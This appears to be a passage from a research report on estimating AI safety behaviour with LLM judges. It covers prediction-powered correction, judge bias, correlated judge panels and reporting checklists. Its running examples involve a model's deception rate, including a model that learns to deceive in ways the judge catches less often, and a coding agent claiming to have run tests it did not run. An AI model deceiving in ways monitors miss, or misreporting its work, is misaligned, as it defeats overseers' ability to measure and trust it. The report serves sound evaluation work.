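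PPI needs a random sample of transcripts for humans to label. Developers must not use the same labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is. They can, however, use the judge's scores to group transcripts before sampling. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted items into ten bands by score and sampled each band in proportion to its size. With this sampling, the best correction of the kind PPI uses reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

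When a behaviour is rare, labelling a larger share of the flagged transcripts is more efficient. In the deception example, using about a quarter of the labels on flagged transcripts would in theory reduce the total needed for a one-point margin from 970 to about 345. But people would then find only one or two deceptive transcripts among the 255 or so unflagged ones they read, so they would have little idea how many the judge had missed. Liu and colleagues found that uneven sampling can make estimates worse when human verdicts vary on transcripts that the judge scores confidently.

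### A false finding despite good agreement

Developers often check that a judge agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if they were human labels. Arawjo uses 860 essays by students learning English to show how this can go wrong. Six LLM judges scored the essays. On a sample of 120, their average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained raters, a level researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement. A standard test on the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference in quality between the four essay topics (p = 0.00019), but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

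The judges had overrated essays on one topic by an average of 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. After PPI corrected for this, the difference between the topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). But the judges' scores added fairly little information. Combined with them, the 30 human labels for each topic were as informative as about 47 labels alone. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples, PPI and the human labels alone each gave a false finding 3.7% of the time.

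In his simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with agreement this high makes few random errors, so even a small consistent bias looks significant. A safety comparison would have the same problem if a judge were slightly more lenient towards one model's style.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regression model, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, for detecting bias in automated graders. The regression predicts each score from the grader, the model that wrote the answer, and features such as length. With enough human scores, adding a term for each combination of grader and model should reveal a grader that is harsh on only one model. The method also gives a margin of error for agreement statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate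 it on simulated data, so their results don't show how biased current graders are.

### Reusing labels from an earlier model

Labelling a sample for every new model is expensive, so developers may want to reuse the error rates they measured on an earlier model. Lee and colleagues show that if nothing but the rate of bad behaviour has changed, the prevalence correction is still valid with those error rates, but PPI with the old labels is biased.

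Reusing the judge's old error rates fails if the judge makes different errors on the new model. Suppose the new model never deceives anyone, but its style lowers the judge's specificity from 97% to 95%. The judge will flag 5% of its transcripts, and correcting with the old error rates will give an estimated deception rate of 2.6%. Or suppose the new model has learned to deceive in ways the judge catches only 40% of the time instead of 80%. If the true rate is still 2.6%, the corrected estimate falls to about 1.2%, so deception appears to have halved even though it hasn't changed.

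Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting two real models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse their ranking. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates. The same quantity, written earlier as 1 − a − b, determines how much a policy learns from a noisy grader.

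With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, and making weaker claims when those rates differ or the judge is poor. Passing these checks does not guarantee a correct conclusion. On maths questions, where the two models were almost tied, the checks looked acceptable, but using shared error rates again led to a confident and wrong conclusion.

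### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation of r, the panel is roughly as informative as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between them was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best member, which slightly favours it. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

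All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A developer who sent only disputed cases for human review would miss these errors, so the human sample must include cases where all the judges agree.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer judges on data that included 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The table compares the judges' choices with the dataset's labels.

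| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 65% | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 68% | 67.3% | 2.0 |
| All eleven | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 |

The mixed panel did best, but its three-point lead could be chance because there were only 300 pairs. On a general benchmark, leading models from different companies made errors that were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). The error correlation between leading models and small open ones was 0.07. Adding a weaker but different kind of judge may therefore provide more independent evidence than adding another leading one.

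Some of these shared errors may be wrong labels, or cases where people disagree. If a label is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels on the general benchmark hardly changed the correlation, but disputes about safety aren't random, so the result may not hold for them.

Treating each judge's vote as separate evidence also exaggerates certainty. In one set of comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, a test that treated votes this way found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair of answers once.

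### Clearer questions and separate graders

Narrow yes-or-no questions can make a judge more reliable, but some still require interpretation. In the test on users with signs of psychosis, kappa was 0.97 for a missing referral to help and only 0.34 for embellishment. False alarms also add up across questions. A judge that flags a transcript for failing any of five criteria, with 99% specificity on each, has an overall specificity of only about 95% if the errors are independent. The resulting 5% false-alarm rate would account for every flag in the deception example. Developers should therefore correct the scores for each criterion separately before combining them.

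The rating scale also affects how closely LLM judges agree with people. Li and colleagues found the weakest agreement on a 0–10 scale, which is close to the 1–10 scale used by Petri and Bloom. A 0–5 scale produced the strongest agreement overall and may be worth testing, but the best scale varied between tasks, and each task had only 25 human-rated items. Changing the scale also would not correct a judge that misunderstands the behaviour.

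Discussion between experts can remove misreadings from the human labels. Agreement in TASTE rose from 53% to 68%, but part of that rise came from leaving out less confident preferences. Experts may also persuade each other of a mistake, so developers should keep the experts' original verdicts.

A grader kept out of training catches some problems that the training judge misses. Scale AI's separate panel rejected up to 75% of the new credit that a weak judge gave during training. But if leading models from different companies share as many errors as Hossain and colleagues found, a grader from another company will often miss the same problems as the training judge. A random sample of human labels is a more independent check, because people's mistakes are less likely to match those of a language model.

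### When people disagree about the standard

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. That is reasonable for a factual question, such as whether a coding agent ran the tests it claimed to have run. If two readers disagree, one has made a mistake, and a third reader or a second look at the transcript can usually settle it.

When experts have different standards, the corrected rate depends on whose labels the developer uses. In the counselling test MHSafeEval, correcting the judge towards one expert's labels would give a harmful rate of about 90%, while using the other's would give about 74%. As Arawjo notes, PPI can't create agreement that doesn't exist, so more labels from either expert would make that expert's figure more precise without bringing the two figures closer together.

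The developer could publish both figures, or more if there are more raters. For example, it might report that all five reviewers considered 2% of replies harmful, at least three considered 5% harmful, and at least one considered 14% harmful. A hospital choosing a model could then use the strictest standard (14%), while a general chatbot company might use the majority's (5%).

The developer could instead publish the score with a rule for what counts as harmful. For example, the rule could count a reply as harmful if it recommends a dose without asking what other medicines the person takes. Most remaining disagreements would then be errors that more labels could correct.

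### What to publish with a safety score

Reporting standards are still developing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for chemical and biological evaluations in AI companies' model reports. In 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on draft guidance for automated tests. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Arawjo and Fiedler provide more specific checklists for LLM judges, covering the judge's version and prompt, the human labels, and the correction method.

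The table applies such a checklist to the example with 500 labelled transcripts, and adds whether the grader had any role in training.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Grader | Exact model version, settings, scale and threshold for a flag |
| Prompt | Full text, including the definition of deception |
| Labelled sample | 500 of 10,000 transcripts from the tested model, chosen at random; who labelled them and how they settled disagreements |
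| Agreement with people | Kappa of 0.51; both flagged 12 transcripts, only the judge flagged 18, only people flagged 3, and neither flagged 467 |
| Error rates on this model | Sensitivity 80% (12 of 15); specificity 96.3% (467 of 485) |
| Result | Judge flagged 5%; corrected rate 2.6%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.9% |
| Role in training | Whether this grader, or one like it, supplied rewards, filtered training data or helped choose the released version |

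The sensitivity comes from only 15 deceptive transcripts, so there is little evidence about missed cases. The interval also accounts only for chance in the choice of transcripts to label. Zhou and colleagues tested harmful requests in five wordings each. On average, a single wording revealed only about 53% of the requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one wording. When they sent two of the models the original wording five times, with randomness turned down, they found no new unsafe replies. A safety report should therefore also include the number of wordings the developer tried.
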